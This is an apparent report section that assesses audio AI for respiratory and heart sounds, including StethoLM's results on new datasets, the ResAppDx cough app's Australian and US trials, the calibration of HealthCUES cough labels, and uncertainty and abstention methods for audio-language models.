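On new recordings from the seven collections used in training, StethoLM had a judged accuracy of 47.8% and a BERTScore of 71.8. On the four collections that Wang and colleagues kept out of training, it averaged 25.2% and 64.8. Its accuracy fell by almost half. Its BERTScore fell by only a tenth because its answers still read like the reference answers, even though three quarters were wrong.

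| Dataset | What differs from the training data | BERTScore | Judged accuracy | Best general model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory@TR | Lung sounds from 77 people, recorded on 12 channels and labelled with grades of COPD | 66.2 | 25.7% | 17.7% |
| CinC 2016 | Heart sounds from eight separate databases, labelled only normal or abnormal | 63.3 | 22.2% | 21.5% |
| BMD-HS | Adults with valve disease, where most of the heart recordings in training came from children | 67.3 | 30.4% | 20.9% |
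| FluSense | Short, noisy clips of coughs, sneezes and sniffles | 61.5 | 23.2% | 37.1% |

The 25.2% average is lower than the 28.5% that StethoLM scored on its home questions with no recording. The two sets of questions differ, so this doesn't prove the outside recordings were useless to the model. But stock answers and hints in the questions probably account for some of the 25.2%. The developers could find out how much by repeating the no-recording test on the outside collections, but they don't report doing so.

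Harder questions explain only part of the fall in StethoLM's score. Qwen2.5-Omni, a general model with no special training on either set, scored 21.2% on the home questions and 21.1% on the outside ones. The outside score is an average that gives FluSense a quarter of the weight, although it supplies fewer than a tenth of the questions. On the other three datasets, Qwen averaged 15.8%, about 5 points below its home score, while StethoLM averaged 26.1%, a fall of about 22 points. StethoLM still led Qwen by 10 points on those three, so some of what it learned carried over, but its lead on the home questions was 27 points.

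StethoLM's score of 22.2% on CinC is strangely low. The dataset's only labels are "normal" and "abnormal", and random guessing would get about half of normal/abnormal questions right. StethoLM answered 66.4% of them correctly on test recordings from the datasets it was trained on. The likely reason for the low score is that many of the CinC questions asked for something else, such as a report or an explanation, but the developers don't break the outside results down by task. Some of the reference answers may also contain details that GPT-4o made up from the single word "abnormal", and StethoLM would lose marks for leaving them out.

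BMD-HS is the closest of the four to a real diagnostic task, because echocardiography confirmed the valve disease. It also shows how a model that learned to explain murmurs mostly from children could describe an elderly adult's murmur accurately but name the wrong disease. A harsh murmur in a child may well come from a hole in the heart, while in an elderly adult a narrowed valve is much more likely.

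Qwen scored 14 points higher than StethoLM on FluSense. Qwen's general training includes everyday noises such as sneezes, while StethoLM's training is mostly about disease, which is consistent with StethoLM describing a sniffle as wheezing. The clips average less than two seconds, and StethoLM's software pads each one to ten seconds with silence, so most of its input was silent.

Each dataset differs from the training data in several ways at once, so the results can't show which difference made performance worse. To isolate the effect of the stethoscope, a tester would have to record the same patients with two models of stethoscope, a few minutes apart, and check whether the findings in the text stayed the same.

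### COPD: 91% sensitivity, mostly without outside tests

Published results for fixed outputs look far better. *Accuracy of Deep Learning in Diagnosing Chronic Obstructive Pulmonary Disease* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 56 studies of neural networks that detect or grade COPD. Twelve of the studies used respiratory sounds. Pooling ten sets of sound-based results gave a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 96%.

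Only 13 of the 56 studies used any external validation. Of the rest, 42 relied on cross-validation or on data held back from the same source, and one didn't report its method. Yang and colleagues don't say how many of the 12 sound studies were among the 13. For CT scans, they pooled the external results separately. Specificity was 83% on external data and 88% on internal data, and sensitivity was almost the same. They don't make this comparison for sounds, so a hospital can learn very little from the 91% and 96% about how a sound model would do on its own patients.

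Respiratory@TR, on which StethoLM scored 25.7%, is one of the review's sources of sound data. When a classifier is trained on some of the collection's 77 people and tested on the rest, the test involves no new equipment or labelling. Both were new for StethoLM, which also had to answer in words. CaReAQA scored 53.5% on an outside collection, where the question was simply whether or not the 
person had COPD.

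There are other reasons to doubt the pooled figures. Sixteen of the 56 studies were case-control studies, in which researchers choose people known to have the disease and others known not to. This tends to leave out patients whose diagnosis is uncertain, whom a test must classify in real use. Yang and colleagues still rated the risk of bias from patient selection as low in every study. Their main accuracy estimate also includes a work whose title calls it a clinical protocol, which is a plan for a study rather than its results. They compare the models with human listeners using the 37% sensitivity from Arts and colleagues' review, but that review covers acute lung conditions, so the comparison doesn't show that software is better than doctors at hearing COPD.

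Accuracy for COPD can also be high because the test includes few healthy people. StethoLM's reports led to the right label in 89.4% of recordings in a COPD test by Wang and colleagues. If healthy people were as rare in that test as in the ICBHI selection used for AcuLa, always answering "COPD" would have scored 96%.

### ResAppDx in Perth

ResAppDx is a smartphone app for children with respiratory illness. It finds the coughs in a recording, combines their acoustic features with a few parent-reported symptoms, and gives a yes-or-no result for each of several diseases. Researchers at the University of Queensland developed the algorithms. Because the possible outputs are fixed, it is fairly easy to measure whether the app's performance changed when it was used in another country.

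In June 2017, ResApp Health's *ResApp Provides Updated Australian Paediatric Study Results* reported that the app agreed with doctors' diagnoses about 90% of the time for most diseases. The study had enrolled 1,127 children in Australia, and the developers had adapted the disease definitions to match a US trial already under way. They used leave-one-out cross-validation, training the algorithm on every child but one, testing it on that child, and repeating this for each child. This stops the algorithm from memorising the child it is tested on. However, it doesn't test the algorithm at a new hospital, and the developers had tuned the algorithm on the same children.

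The company reported positive percent agreement (the share of children with a doctor's diagnosis whom the app flagged) and negative percent agreement (the share of children without that diagnosis whom the app cleared). The calculations are the same as for sensitivity and specificity, but the names differ because a doctor's diagnosis is not a reference standard.

Porter, Abeyratne and colleagues (2019) ran a better test in *A prospective multicentre study testing the diagnostic accuracy of an automated cough*. They developed the algorithm on 852 children and tested it on 585 others who arrived later. A panel of paediatricians made each diagnosis from the medical records, without knowing the algorithm's result. Positive agreement with the panel was 97% for asthma and 87% for pneumonia.

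All of these children came to the same two hospitals in Western Australia as the first 852, and specialist research nurses recorded them on the same type of phone. The panel counted a child as having asthma only if the child was wheezing or had a silent chest when recorded. If medicine had already cleared the wheeze, the panel marked the diagnosis "unsure" and the researchers left the child out of the asthma results, which removed 55 of the 585 children. Many children with asthma use an inhaler before they see a doctor, so the 97% doesn't apply to all the patients who would use the app.

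### The first US trial

The trial, called SMARTCOUGH-C, began in December 2016 at Massachusetts General Hospital, Cleveland Clinic and Texas Children's Hospital. According to the register entry reproduced by Syfrah (2016), the target was 1,245 children, and clinicians and patients would not receive the app's diagnosis. The company wanted the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to be above 75% for both kinds of agreement.

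Seven weeks after the good Australian results were announced, ResApp Health's *ResApp Reports Preliminary Top-line Results from SMARTCOUGH-C Study* (2017) said that the app was unlikely to reach this target for any of the six conditions. Comstock's *ResApp blames data collection problems for failure of Smartcough-C trial* gives the positive agreement for asthma as 36%. It had been 92% in the Australian results.

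BiotechDispatch's *ResApp reports preliminary top-line results from SMARTCOUGH-C study* describes the company's two explanations. Hospital staff had treated many children before recording their coughs, against instructions, and many recordings contained another person's cough or too much background noise. ResApp found both problems before it saw the results, so it didn't come up with them afterwards as excuses. Prior treatment could plausibly explain the very low figure for asthma, because an inhaler opens the airways and may change the cough within minutes, though the child still has asthma.

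Still, noise and early treatment are normal in an emergency department. An app that works only in a quiet room and on an untreated child has a narrower use than the company intended. The company didn't think the recordings were the whole problem, either. Its chief scientist also mentioned differences in the US patients and in how US doctors make diagnoses, and proposed retraining the algorithms on the US data to capture them.

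### The second US trial

ResApp ran the trial again with stricter control of audio quality, a central panel of adjudicators and less subjective disease definitions. The company's chief executive, Tony Keating, said in Style Magazine's *ResApp Completes Enrolment in SMARTCOUGH-C-2 Study* that he was confident these changes had dealt with the earlier problems.

Moschovis, Sampayo and colleagues (2019) reported the results in *A Cough Analysis Smartphone Application for Diagnosis of Acute Respiratory Illnesses in Children*. The trial enrolled 1,468 children at the same three US hospitals, and the software could analyse coughs from 1,251 of them. The table gives positive and then negative agreement, in percent.

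| Condition | Australia, cross-validation | Perth, new children | Second US trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma or reactive airways | 92 / 89 | 97 / 91 | 71 / 86 |
| Pneumonia | 89 / 79 | 87 / 85 | 63 / 62 |
| Bronchiolitis | 95 / 94 | 84 / 81 | 76 / 60 |
| Lower respiratory disease | 90 / 92 | 83 / 82 | 73 / 77 |
| Upper respiratory disease | 92 / 89 | 79 / 80 | 77 / 71 |
| Croup | 100 / 96 | 85 / 82 | Too few cases |

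The second trial did much better than the first on asthma, so the recording problems probably mattered. But the results were still well below those from Perth. The pneumonia result was close to useless. If 8 of every 100 children had pneumonia, the app would flag 5 of them, along with 35 who didn't have it.

One difference is how ill the children were. In Perth, 63% of the children came from inpatient wards, compared with 6% in the US trial, where about half came from outpatient clinics or urgent care. Severe disease is probably easier to detect from a cough, and an app trained on very sick children may not recognise milder cases.

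The diagnoses also changed meaning, an annotation shift that better microphones would not fix. In ResApp Health's *CEO's Prepared Statement for Investor Conference Call on the SMARTCOUGH-C-2 Study* (2018), Keating said that US doctors relied much more on chest X-rays to diagnose pneumonia. In Perth, the study's definition of pneumonia required signs in one area, so a child with crackles all over the chest didn't count as having it. The register entry for the second US trial, also reproduced by Syfrah, lists three definitions of pneumonia, two of them based on World Health Organization criteria.

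Keating also defended the results by saying that the first two adjudicators had agreed on only 66% of the children, so the algorithms matched the final diagnosis more often than either adjudicator did. That doesn't follow from the 66% figure. When the first two adjudicators agreed, both matched the final diagnosis. When they disagreed, a third doctor would usually have sided with one of them. On average, each would then have matched the final diagnosis in about 83% of cases (66% plus half of the remaining 34%), which is higher than the algorithms' figures in the seventies. The comparison favours the adjudicators, since their opinions helped to decide the final diagnosis, but it doesn't show that the app was better. Disagreement among doctors can't easily explain the gap between the countries either, because the Perth panel disagreed nearly as often, needing a third opinion for 30% of children.

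The symptom questions are another possible weak point. In the 2017 Australian results, coughs alone gave 80% positive and 71% negative agreement for asthma, and adding age, sex and four symptoms raised these to 92% and 89%. One of the symptoms was wheeze, which was also part of the Perth study's definition of asthma, so the parent's answer came close to supplying the diagnosis. Neither the company's release nor Porter and colleagues report how well the questions would have done without the coughs. Parents in another country might use "wheeze" differently, and the app could not detect the difference.

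### What happened to the product

FDAnews' *ResApp Gains CE Mark for Respiratory Disease Diagnostic App* lists pneumonia and croup among the uses that the European mark covered. The mark came in August 2019 and was supported by the 585-child Perth study, according to HIT Consultant's *ResApp Awarded CE Mark for Smartphone-Based Diagnostic Test for Respiratory Disease* (2019). By then, the US trial had produced its poor results for pneumonia.

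In the United States, the company chose not to seek authorization for diagnosing pneumonia. Stockhead's *ResApp won't be diagnosing croup with its coughing smartphone app* reports that the company also left out croup because only 29 children in the trial had it. It applied for the other three uses: asthma, lower respiratory disease and upper respiratory disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rejected the application in March 2020. *FDA rejects de novo application for Aussie digital health company* (Sami, 2020) reports that the agency wanted more evidence that the clinical benefits outweighed the risks. An accuracy trial in which clinicians never see the app's answer can't provide much of that evidence.

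The same month, the company announced that it had integrated the app with Coviu, an Australian video consultation platform, according to The Market Online. This was another new setting, because research nurses had held the phone in Perth, while a parent would presumably hold it during a video consultation. Porter and colleagues had suggested using the app for telehealth but said that this use needed evaluation.

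ResApp's later COVID-19 test also did worse when tested independently. In a pilot with 741 patients in the United States and India, it detected 92% of infections (sensitivity) and correctly cleared 80% of uninfected people (specificity), according to MobiHealthNews' *Pfizer offers AU$100 million for Australian company*. An independent study in 2022 found 84% and 58%. Pfizer had agreed to buy the company at a price that depended on the test reaching 86% and 71%. Stockhead reported that after the test missed those targets, the price fell from 20.7 to 14.6 Australian cents a share.

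### Age and equipment

Averages across all patients can hide how little a model has been tested on one group of them. Porter and colleagues give separate results for children under two, but only 10 of those in the asthma analysis had asthma, and the app flagged 8 of them. (The paper's text gives 98% for asthma in this group, apparently copied from the older children's results.) The app flagged all 6 who had pneumonia, but with so few cases the confidence interval runs from 54% to 100%. In the bronchiolitis analysis, only 26 of the 157 children didn't have the disease, so the negative agreement of 81% could be anything from 61% to 93%.

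Young children were also more likely to get no result, partly because toddlers can't cough on request. The researchers could analyse 84% of those aged two or under and 92% of older children. In the second US trial, 15% of all children had no usable coughs. Accuracy figures leave these children out, but a clinic would still have to decide what to do with them.

The Perth study used the iPhone 6 and the US trial used the iPhone 6S, so a change of phone is unlikely to explain the lower US results. Because the phones were so similar, the trials can't show how well the app would work with a cheap phone or an old microphone. Porter and colleagues also don't report accuracy by sex or body size.

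### How a clinic could detect a shift

Suppose a yes/no app normally flags 15% of children for asthma. If the share drops to 5% after a hospital changes its phones, anyone looking at the weekly totals can see the change. With free text, there are no totals until somebody decides what to count, including whether "Possible wheezing, suggesting airway constriction" and "findings may reflect obstructive disease" are the same result. A clinician who reads one report at a time is even less likely to notice a problem, because if StethoLM mistook a sniffle for a wheeze, its report would look exactly like its report of a real wheeze.

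Software could extract from each report the sounds named, their location, the diagnosis, how certain the wording is, and whether the model declined to answer. The clinic could then count these entries by site, device and age group. The extraction needs its own checks, since a poorly written program would count "no crackles" as a report of crackles.

Counting outputs isn't enough, because missed wheezes and invented ones can cancel out. Comparing the inputs is a much better way to detect new equipment, as Roschewitz and colleagues found with mammograms. For body sounds, a developer could store the encoder's vectors for the recordings used in validation, and regularly test whether the vectors from new recordings have a similar distribution. Logging the stethoscope model, software version, sampling rate and background noise would also help. These checks don't require a diagnosis, so they could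 raise an alarm within days. However, they can't show whether the text has become less accurate, and a harmless change could set them off.

To find that out, the clinic has to compare a random sample of reports with confirmed diagnoses. The sample must include patients whom the model called healthy, or the comparison won't reveal missed disease. For example, positive agreement for asthma fell from 97% in Perth to 71% in the United States. To detect a drop that large, a clinic could check 20 children with confirmed asthma and investigate if the app missed at least 4. This check has about a 0.3% chance of a false alarm if the app still catches 97% of cases, and an 87% chance of detecting the problem if the app catches 71%.

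If 15% of patients have asthma, finding those 20 children means confirming the diagnoses of about 130. If 8% have pneumonia, it means confirming 250. A yes/no app needs this check once for each disease on its list, but a model that writes free-text diagnoses can name any disease it has learned about, and a clinic might wait years to see 20 cases of the rarer ones.

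## HealthCUES: stated confidence about a cough during a patient call

HealthCUES is the first system described in this report that gives a numerical confidence with its findings. It is a cough monitor from Hippocratic AI, a US company that sells voice agents for phoning patients, and it works during the call. In *From Sound to Symptom*, Laud, Mahal and Mukherjee (2026) describe how it names the type of cough, states a confidence such as 0.88 and prompts the agent to ask about the cough. They don't report how often answers given with a confidence of 0.88 are right.

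### From a cough to a question

HealthCUES runs on Qwen3-Omni, the best of the general models tested on StethoBench. Its developers appear to have used only prompts to adapt the model for coughs.

During the call, software keeps the most recent audio in memory. When the patient stops speaking, it gives the model a stretch of that audio, starting two seconds before the patient began to speak. In parallel, the model classifies the sound as coughing, throat clearing or neither, labels any cough as dry, wet, barking or whooping, and estimates when the cough started and ended. The output has a fixed format, such as `[wet][0.88]` for a wet cough with a confidence of 0.88. The format has no code for "can't tell", so even a muffled cough gets one of the four types, and doubt can only be shown by a low confidence number.

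A set of rules then determines whether to prompt the agent to react to the cough. The rules compare the time spent coughing with the time spent speaking over the last minute, impose a quiet period after each prompt, and block a prompt if the agent has just mentioned the cough. If the rules allow a prompt, the software writes an instruction for the part of the agent that plans what to say. In one published example, the software writes that the patient has coughed twice, that it sounds like a wet cough, and that the agent should ask about it. The agent then asks, "Does it feel like you're bringing anything up?"

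That instruction leaves out the confidence, as do the others on the conference poster by Laud and colleagues, such as "Prolonged barking cough. Raise it now." Once a cough has passed the rules, the planner seems to receive the same words whether the label is doubtful or near-certain. The developers don't publish the thresholds or explain how much the confidence counts towards them.

### Use with patients

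HealthCUES is very probably in use with patients, but nobody outside the company knows how widely. Hippocratic AI announced version 5.0 of Polaris, the system behind its agents, on 30 April 2026. The product page, *Polaris 5.0*, lists cough detection as a new feature and names the same four types of cough. It doesn't mention HealthCUES by name, but the poster says that the audio buffering tested in the paper "runs in production".

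Hippocratic AI claims more than 60 customer organisations and over 200 million patient interactions in its entry on Amazon's software marketplace, and lists cough detection among the features of Polaris 5.0. It does not say in how many calls the feature was switched on or prompted a question. The company also says the service excludes children under two, which rules out many of the patients for whom a barking or whooping cough would matter most, since croup mainly affects small children and whooping cough is most dangerous in babies.

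### Good at hearing coughs, poor at naming them

Laud and colleagues tested HealthCUES on 847 conversation segments (12.3 hours), which the company had collected to resemble its own calls. Some recordings were telephone quality and others came directly from a microphone. Three US clinicians labelled the coughs. HealthCUES detected coughs with an F1 of 93%. Three other detectors scored between 59% and 80%, but the developers warn that the detectors differ too much in size and training for a fair ranking.

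The detector also did well in external validation on 719 segments from a public collection of recorded meetings. When it reported a cough there, it was right 99% of the time, but it missed 24% of the coughs.

Naming the type of cough was much harder. For a given type, an F1 score of *F* means the model made 2(1 − *F*)/*F* errors for each correct answer, counting both the coughs of that type that it missed and the other coughs that it wrongly gave that label.

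| Type of cough | F1 | Errors for every 10 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.89 | 2 or 3 |
| Wet | 0.55 | 16 |
| Barking | 0.23 | 67 |
| Whooping | 0.24 | 63 |

The paper doesn't separate misses from false labels. If nearly all the errors for barking coughs were misses, HealthCUES's "barking" label could be trusted, but if they were mostly false labels, it would rarely be right. Laud and colleagues also don't say how many coughs of each type they had, only that barking and whooping coughs were rare, so those two scores could change a lot with more data.

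The abstract gives a higher figure of 0.75 for cough type, but this is an average over only wet and dry coughs, weighted by how common each is, which favours dry coughs. The unweighted average over all four types is 0.48. The developers acknowledge later in the paper that only the distinction between wet and dry is dependable at present. Even that is generous, since the score for wet coughs is 0.55.

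The labels are imperfect too. The clinicians' agreement on cough type had a kappa of 0.67, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If two people would agree on half the coughs by chance, a kappa of 0.67 means that they agreed on about five in six. Clinicians who agree can still both be wrong, and in the study by Smith and colleagues, experienced listeners were right about mucus only 76% of the time. At best, then, a confidence of 0.88 would be the chance that a clinician would call the cough wet, not the chance that the patient has mucus in the airways.

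In the user study, three nurses each went through six scripted scenarios, and no patients took part. The nurses found the agent's questions natural when it had reacted correctly, and confirmed that it changed course when it was meant to. The agent was less consistent when a cough overlapped with its own speech, and its timing needed work when the coughing went on for long. The paper doesn't describe any check that a cough comes from the patient, although ResApp Health found that coughs from other people were one of the problems in the recordings from its first US trial.

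### Lower thresholds for the weakest labels

HealthCUES reacts more readily to wet, barking and whooping coughs than to brief dry ones because its developers consider them more urgent, but these are the three types it is worst at recognising.

A lower threshold for a more serious cough can make sense. Suppose that asking about a real wet cough does as much good as four unnecessary questions do harm. If *p* is the chance that the cough is wet, asking is worthwhile when 4*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 20%. For a dry cough, where a question might do only as much good as one unnecessary question does harm, *p* would have to be above 50%. But the number compared with the threshold has to be the real chance of being right. If only one in ten coughs labelled "barking" with a confidence of 0.6 is barking, the agent will ask about far more of them than its designers intended.

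The developers' main defence is that mistakes do little harm. Laud and colleagues say that HealthCUES provides information about coughs rather than a diagnosis, and triggers questions rather than clinical recommendations. In a company post that shares the paper's title, *From Sound to Symptom*, Mukherjee, Mahal and Laud (2026) add that patients often don't mention a cough because they are used to it or think it irrelevant, whereas a clinician would hear it and ask.

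This is a good argument for detecting coughs but a weak one for naming their type. A question takes a few seconds, and the patient's answer can correct the model. If HealthCUES labels a dry cough as wet, the patient will say that nothing is coming up. But the agent could ask every coughing patient how long the cough has lasted and whether it brings anything up, and would learn more from the answers than from a label with an F1 of 0.55. To justify the labels, the developers would have to compare asking questions chosen by cough type with asking everyone the same questions, and they don't report doing so.

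The defence also depends on the label being used only to choose the agent's next question. But Mukherjee and colleagues say that the agent can flag concerning patterns for human review. A nurse who reads "barking cough" in a flag will probably take it as a finding, and the paper associates barking coughs with croup and whooping ones with pertussis (whooping cough). The post gives the 93% and the 0.75 but not the scores for individual cough types, which a nurse would need to know how far to trust the label.

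### What 0.88 ought to mean

Laud and colleagues report no test of calibration and don't say how HealthCUES produces its confidence. The model may write the number after the word "wet", predicting the digits as it would any other text, or the software may calculate the number from the model's internal probabilities. Either way, a tester can check the number against labelled coughs.

The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts the answers into groups with similar stated confidence, then compares the average confidence in each group with the share of answers that were right. If group *b* contains $n_b$ of the *N* answers, then

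$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\,\text{share right}_b - \text{average confidence}_b\,\big|$$

Here is a made-up example with 200 coughs:

| Stated confidence | Coughs | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 100 | 70 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 0.70 | 60 | 39 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| 0.50 | 40 | 20 | 0.50 | 0 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.115. On average, stated confidence differs from accuracy by 11.5 percentage points, and most of this error comes from the answers given with the highest confidence.

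A low ECE can hide poor calibration for particular types of cough. Suppose HealthCUES labels 100 coughs, each with a confidence of 0.80. It calls 80 of them dry and is right about 72, and it calls 20 wet and is right about 8. Overall, 80 of the 100 labels are right, so the ECE is zero. But a "dry" label is right 90% of the time and a "wet" label only 40%. Because HealthCUES performs so differently across types and also treats them differently, its calibration needs to be checked separately for each type.

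For each type of cough at each level of confidence, a tester needs between 40 and 100 labelled examples to measure the share of right answers to within about 10 percentage points. Barking coughs are rare, and the paper says that the system doesn't store call audio, so nobody can label the coughs from past calls.

When the agent asks whether a patient's cough is bringing anything up, the reply roughly indicates whether the cough is wet, and the company could compare it with the confidence recorded at the time. The newer Polaris 6 Ultra might make this easier. *Hippocratic AI Unveils Polaris 6 Ultra to Deliver Real-Time Bedside Intuition* (Pennic, 2026) reports that it logs every planning decision against the transcript so that medical directors can review what the model flagged. However, the check would cover only coughs above the threshold, because the other patients wouldn't be asked the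 question.

### Where a confidence number can come from

Token probability is the source of confidence that takes the least computation. When HealthCUES writes "wet", the software can look up the probability that the model gave to that word. This works well when the whole answer depends on one token. In a longer answer, the first token may be "The", which gives no information about the patient. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens doesn't solve this, because long answers get low probabilities just for being long, and because the probability can be split between different wordings of the same answer. If the model's two likely answers are "wet cough" and "productive cough", each gets a probability of about half, even though they mean the same thing.

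Semantic entropy is designed to ignore differences in wording. The software has the model answer the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of words, and groups together the answers that mean the same. A second language model does the grouping, by checking whether each answer implies the other. If $p_k$ is the share of answers in group *k*, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

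If six of ten answers mean that the cough is wet, three that it is dry and one that it is barking, then *H* is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90 nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. *H* would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning and 2.30 if each had a different meaning. Converting entropy into a probability of being right, such as 0.88, takes a further step.

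A developer can also use P(True), a method in which the model checks its own answer. The software gives the model its answer and the recording, and prompts it to judge whether the recording supports the answer. The model must reply "true" or "false", and the probability it assigns to "true" serves as the confidence.

### Two studies that seem to disagree

*Walking Through Uncertainty* (Kuan, Huang and Lee, April 2026) compared these methods on three audio-language models and six sets of questions. The models answered each question once for grading and ten more times to measure uncertainty. The score was an AUC, here the chance that a wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty than a right one. The table averages the published results over the three models. The last column covers one set of questions about sounds that may not be in the clip and another that includes questions with no valid answer.

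| Method | Four general sets | Absent sounds and unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| The same, counting options chosen | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| P(True) | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Probability of the answer, adjusted for length | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Probability of the answer, unadjusted | 0.62 | 0.71 |

On the general questions, methods based on meaning or self-checking clearly did better than those based on token probabilities. On the other two sets, which are closer to the problem of invented findings, meaning-based and probability-based methods scored almost the same, and self-checking became erratic. For Audio Flamingo 3, P(True) scored 0.89 on the set with unanswerable questions but 0.44 on absent sounds, where it tended to give wrong answers higher confidence than right ones.

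*Broadening Uncertainty Estimation for Audio Question Answering Across Methods, Formats, and Inputs* (Grace and Wang, September 2026) reports what looks like the opposite result. Grace and Wang tested four models on five of the same six sets, in multiple-choice form. The probability of the first token had an average AUC of 0.740 and required no extra runs of the model, while semantic entropy from ten samples had an average AUC of 0.708.

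The two studies' results are compatible because they used different kinds of token probability. Grace and Wang told the models to begin with the letter of the chosen option, so the first token was the decision. Kuan and colleagues used the probability of whole answers, which mixes the decision with wording and length, and never tested the first token alone. When one token carries the decision, its probability is a very good measure, but averaging it with the probabilities of the surrounding tokens spoils the measure.

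Free text usually has no such token. Grace and Wang also removed the options from four of the sets and had the models answer in their own words. Average accuracy fell from 57.6% to 36.6%. Semantic entropy scored 0.697, entropy at the answer's least certain token scored 0.694, and first-token entropy averaged about 0.68 across the published results. HealthCUES gives the type as one of four codes, so first-token probability would be the natural measure to try. For a paragraph from StethoLM, semantic entropy or the least certain token would work better, though either would probably be weaker than in a multiple-choice test.

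The one benefit of dropping the options was that accuracy rose from 49.9% to 59.4% on the set that includes unanswerable questions, probably because free-text answers made it easier for the models to indicate that a question had no answer. HealthCUES uses fixed codes, so models can't answer it in their own words.

Both studies measured ranking, not calibration. An AUC stays the same if every confidence is cut in half, so even a perfect AUC wouldn't show that answers given with 0.88 confidence are right 88% of the time. A model that is right three times in four and always gives a confidence of 0.75 is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to doubt. A clinic needs both good ranking and good calibration. Both studies also used recordings of general speech, music and everyday sounds, not clinical audio.

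Models also don't necessarily make good use of the confidence scores they are given. Grace and Wang gave models their own scores and let them revise their answers, which lowered accuracy by 10 to 12 percentage points, and by up to 24 when the models reasoned first. Kuan and colleagues had more success with a fixed rule that sent uncertain questions to a slower, step-by-step method, but only on question sets where the slower method was at least as accurate. HealthCUES has an unusually good fallback when it is uncertain, because it can ask the patient.

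### Ten identical answers with nothing behind them

All these methods measure how confident a model is in its answer, not whether the recording supports it. A model that tends to give the same answer whatever the recording will be very confident.

Nearly all the ICBHI recordings used for AcuLa come from people with COPD. A model that ignored the sound and always wrote "COPD" with a confidence of 0.96 would have a semantic entropy of zero on these recordings, because it would give the same answer every time. Its calibration error would also be practically zero, because it would be correct for about 96% of them. These scores would be misleading, since the model would write the same diagnosis for a blank file, much as StethoLM does for some questions.

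Real models do become less sure when the recording is missing, but not by much. When Grace and Wang removed the audio and left the question and options, average accuracy fell by 17.8 percentage points, but the average entropy over ten samples rose only from 0.54 to 0.67. A clinic that had set its alarm threshold using normal recordings could easily miss a change that small. The scores also became worse at identifying errors, which were now more common. The AUC for first-token probability fell by 0.108, compared with 0.010 when they removed the question instead. They conclude that uncertainty depends much more on the audio than on the question. This holds for their comparison, but partly because the options often reveal the question. For example, "a dog barking" and "a car horn" make the question fairly obvious.

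It is possible to measure how much of the confidence comes from the recording. One of Grace and Wang's scores runs the model a second time on silence. If the chosen answer has probability $c$ with the recording and $c_0$ with silence, the score is

$$c\,(c - c_0)$$

An answer with a probability of 0.9 both with the recording and with silence scores 0. If silence lowers the probability to 0.3, the score is 0.54. This method was the best for all four models on one of the five sets, but its average AUC over all five was about 0.68, below the 0.74 for plain first-token probability. One reason is that an answer can be right without coming from the sound, and such answers get a low score. This makes the method worse at detecting errors, but a clinician may want that warning when a diagnosis is supposed to be based on a recording.

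Asking the model whether the audio supported its answer worked less well, with an average AUC of 0.596. Without audio, the average fell to 0.516, barely better than guessing which answers were wrong.

Maheshwari and Raina (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, looked for signs of uncertainty in a small music model by changing things that shouldn't affect its answers. They gave it 1,187 multiple-choice questions, with the options in four different orders, and averaged the results. Accuracy rose from 55.7% to 59.2%, and the averaged probabilities were better for identifying wrong answers. Adding slight noise to the recording, compressing it or shifting it in time helped less. A developer could do the same with coughs, since slight noise on the line shouldn't change whether a cough is labelled wet.

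But the same model scored 50.7% with silence in place of the music. Many of its answers must have come from the text alone, and those could stay the same under any amount of reshuffling. Maheshwari and Raina found that some confidently wrong answers remained under every method, and they recommend using the scores as a filter, not as the probability that an answer is right.

### Deciding when to decline

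Conformal abstention is a method for choosing a filter's cut-off, and it comes with a guarantee. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, start with a set of calibration questions whose right answers are known. The model answers them all, and each answer gets an uncertainty score by any of the methods above. The developer chooses what share of questions the model should answer, and the software sets the cut-off at the score that separates that share from the rest. After that, the model answers when its uncertainty is at or below the cut-off and otherwise says that it doesn't know.

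Suppose the calibration set has 999 coughs, the model answers correctly for 600 of them, and the developer wants it to answer half the time. The cut-off is then the 500th lowest uncertainty. If 420 of the 500 answers at or below the cut-off are right, the method guarantees a probability of at least 50% that the model will answer for the next cough and, if it does, a probability of at least about 84% that the answer will be right. Without abstention, the model would be right 60% of the time. Better uncertainty scores raise the 84% because they put more of the right answers below the cut-off.

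The second guarantee is slightly weaker than it sounds because its proof treats the share of right answers in the calibration set as the true probability of a right answer. When the set is small, that share is only an approximation.

Xu and colleagues developed an uncertainty score based on changes in a model's internal vectors. In tests on six sets of text questions, language models using this score were right on an average of 75% of the questions they answered rather than declined. These models took no audio, so none of the four studies of uncertainty described here tested a clinical recording. The HealthCUES paper used realistic patient conversations but didn't test its confidence.

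Conformal abstention depends on an assumption called exchangeability, which means that new cases resemble the calibration cases as if both had been drawn at random from the same pool. The kinds of dataset shift that lowered ResAppDx's accuracy in US hospitals would violate this assumption. If a phone network changed how it compresses calls, HealthCUES could make more errors without becoming less confident, and the extra errors would pass the cut-off.

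The guarantee is also an average over all cases. In the example, the model could be right about 84% of the coughs it chose to name and still be wrong about every barking cough, if barking coughs were rare enough. To avoid that, the developer would need a separate cut-off for each type of cough, and enough labelled barking and whooping coughs to set them. Laud and colleagues say they are still collecting those.

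## AI stethoscopes with fixed outputs: what clinical trials found

Two randomised trials have compared care with and without the Eko DUO, an AI stethoscope from the US company Eko Health that gives only yes-or-no results. The larger trial, in UK general practices, found no increase in heart failure diagnoses. In the smaller one, in Nigerian hospitals, screening with the stethoscope found twice as many women with weakened hearts as usual care did.

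### What the stethoscope reports

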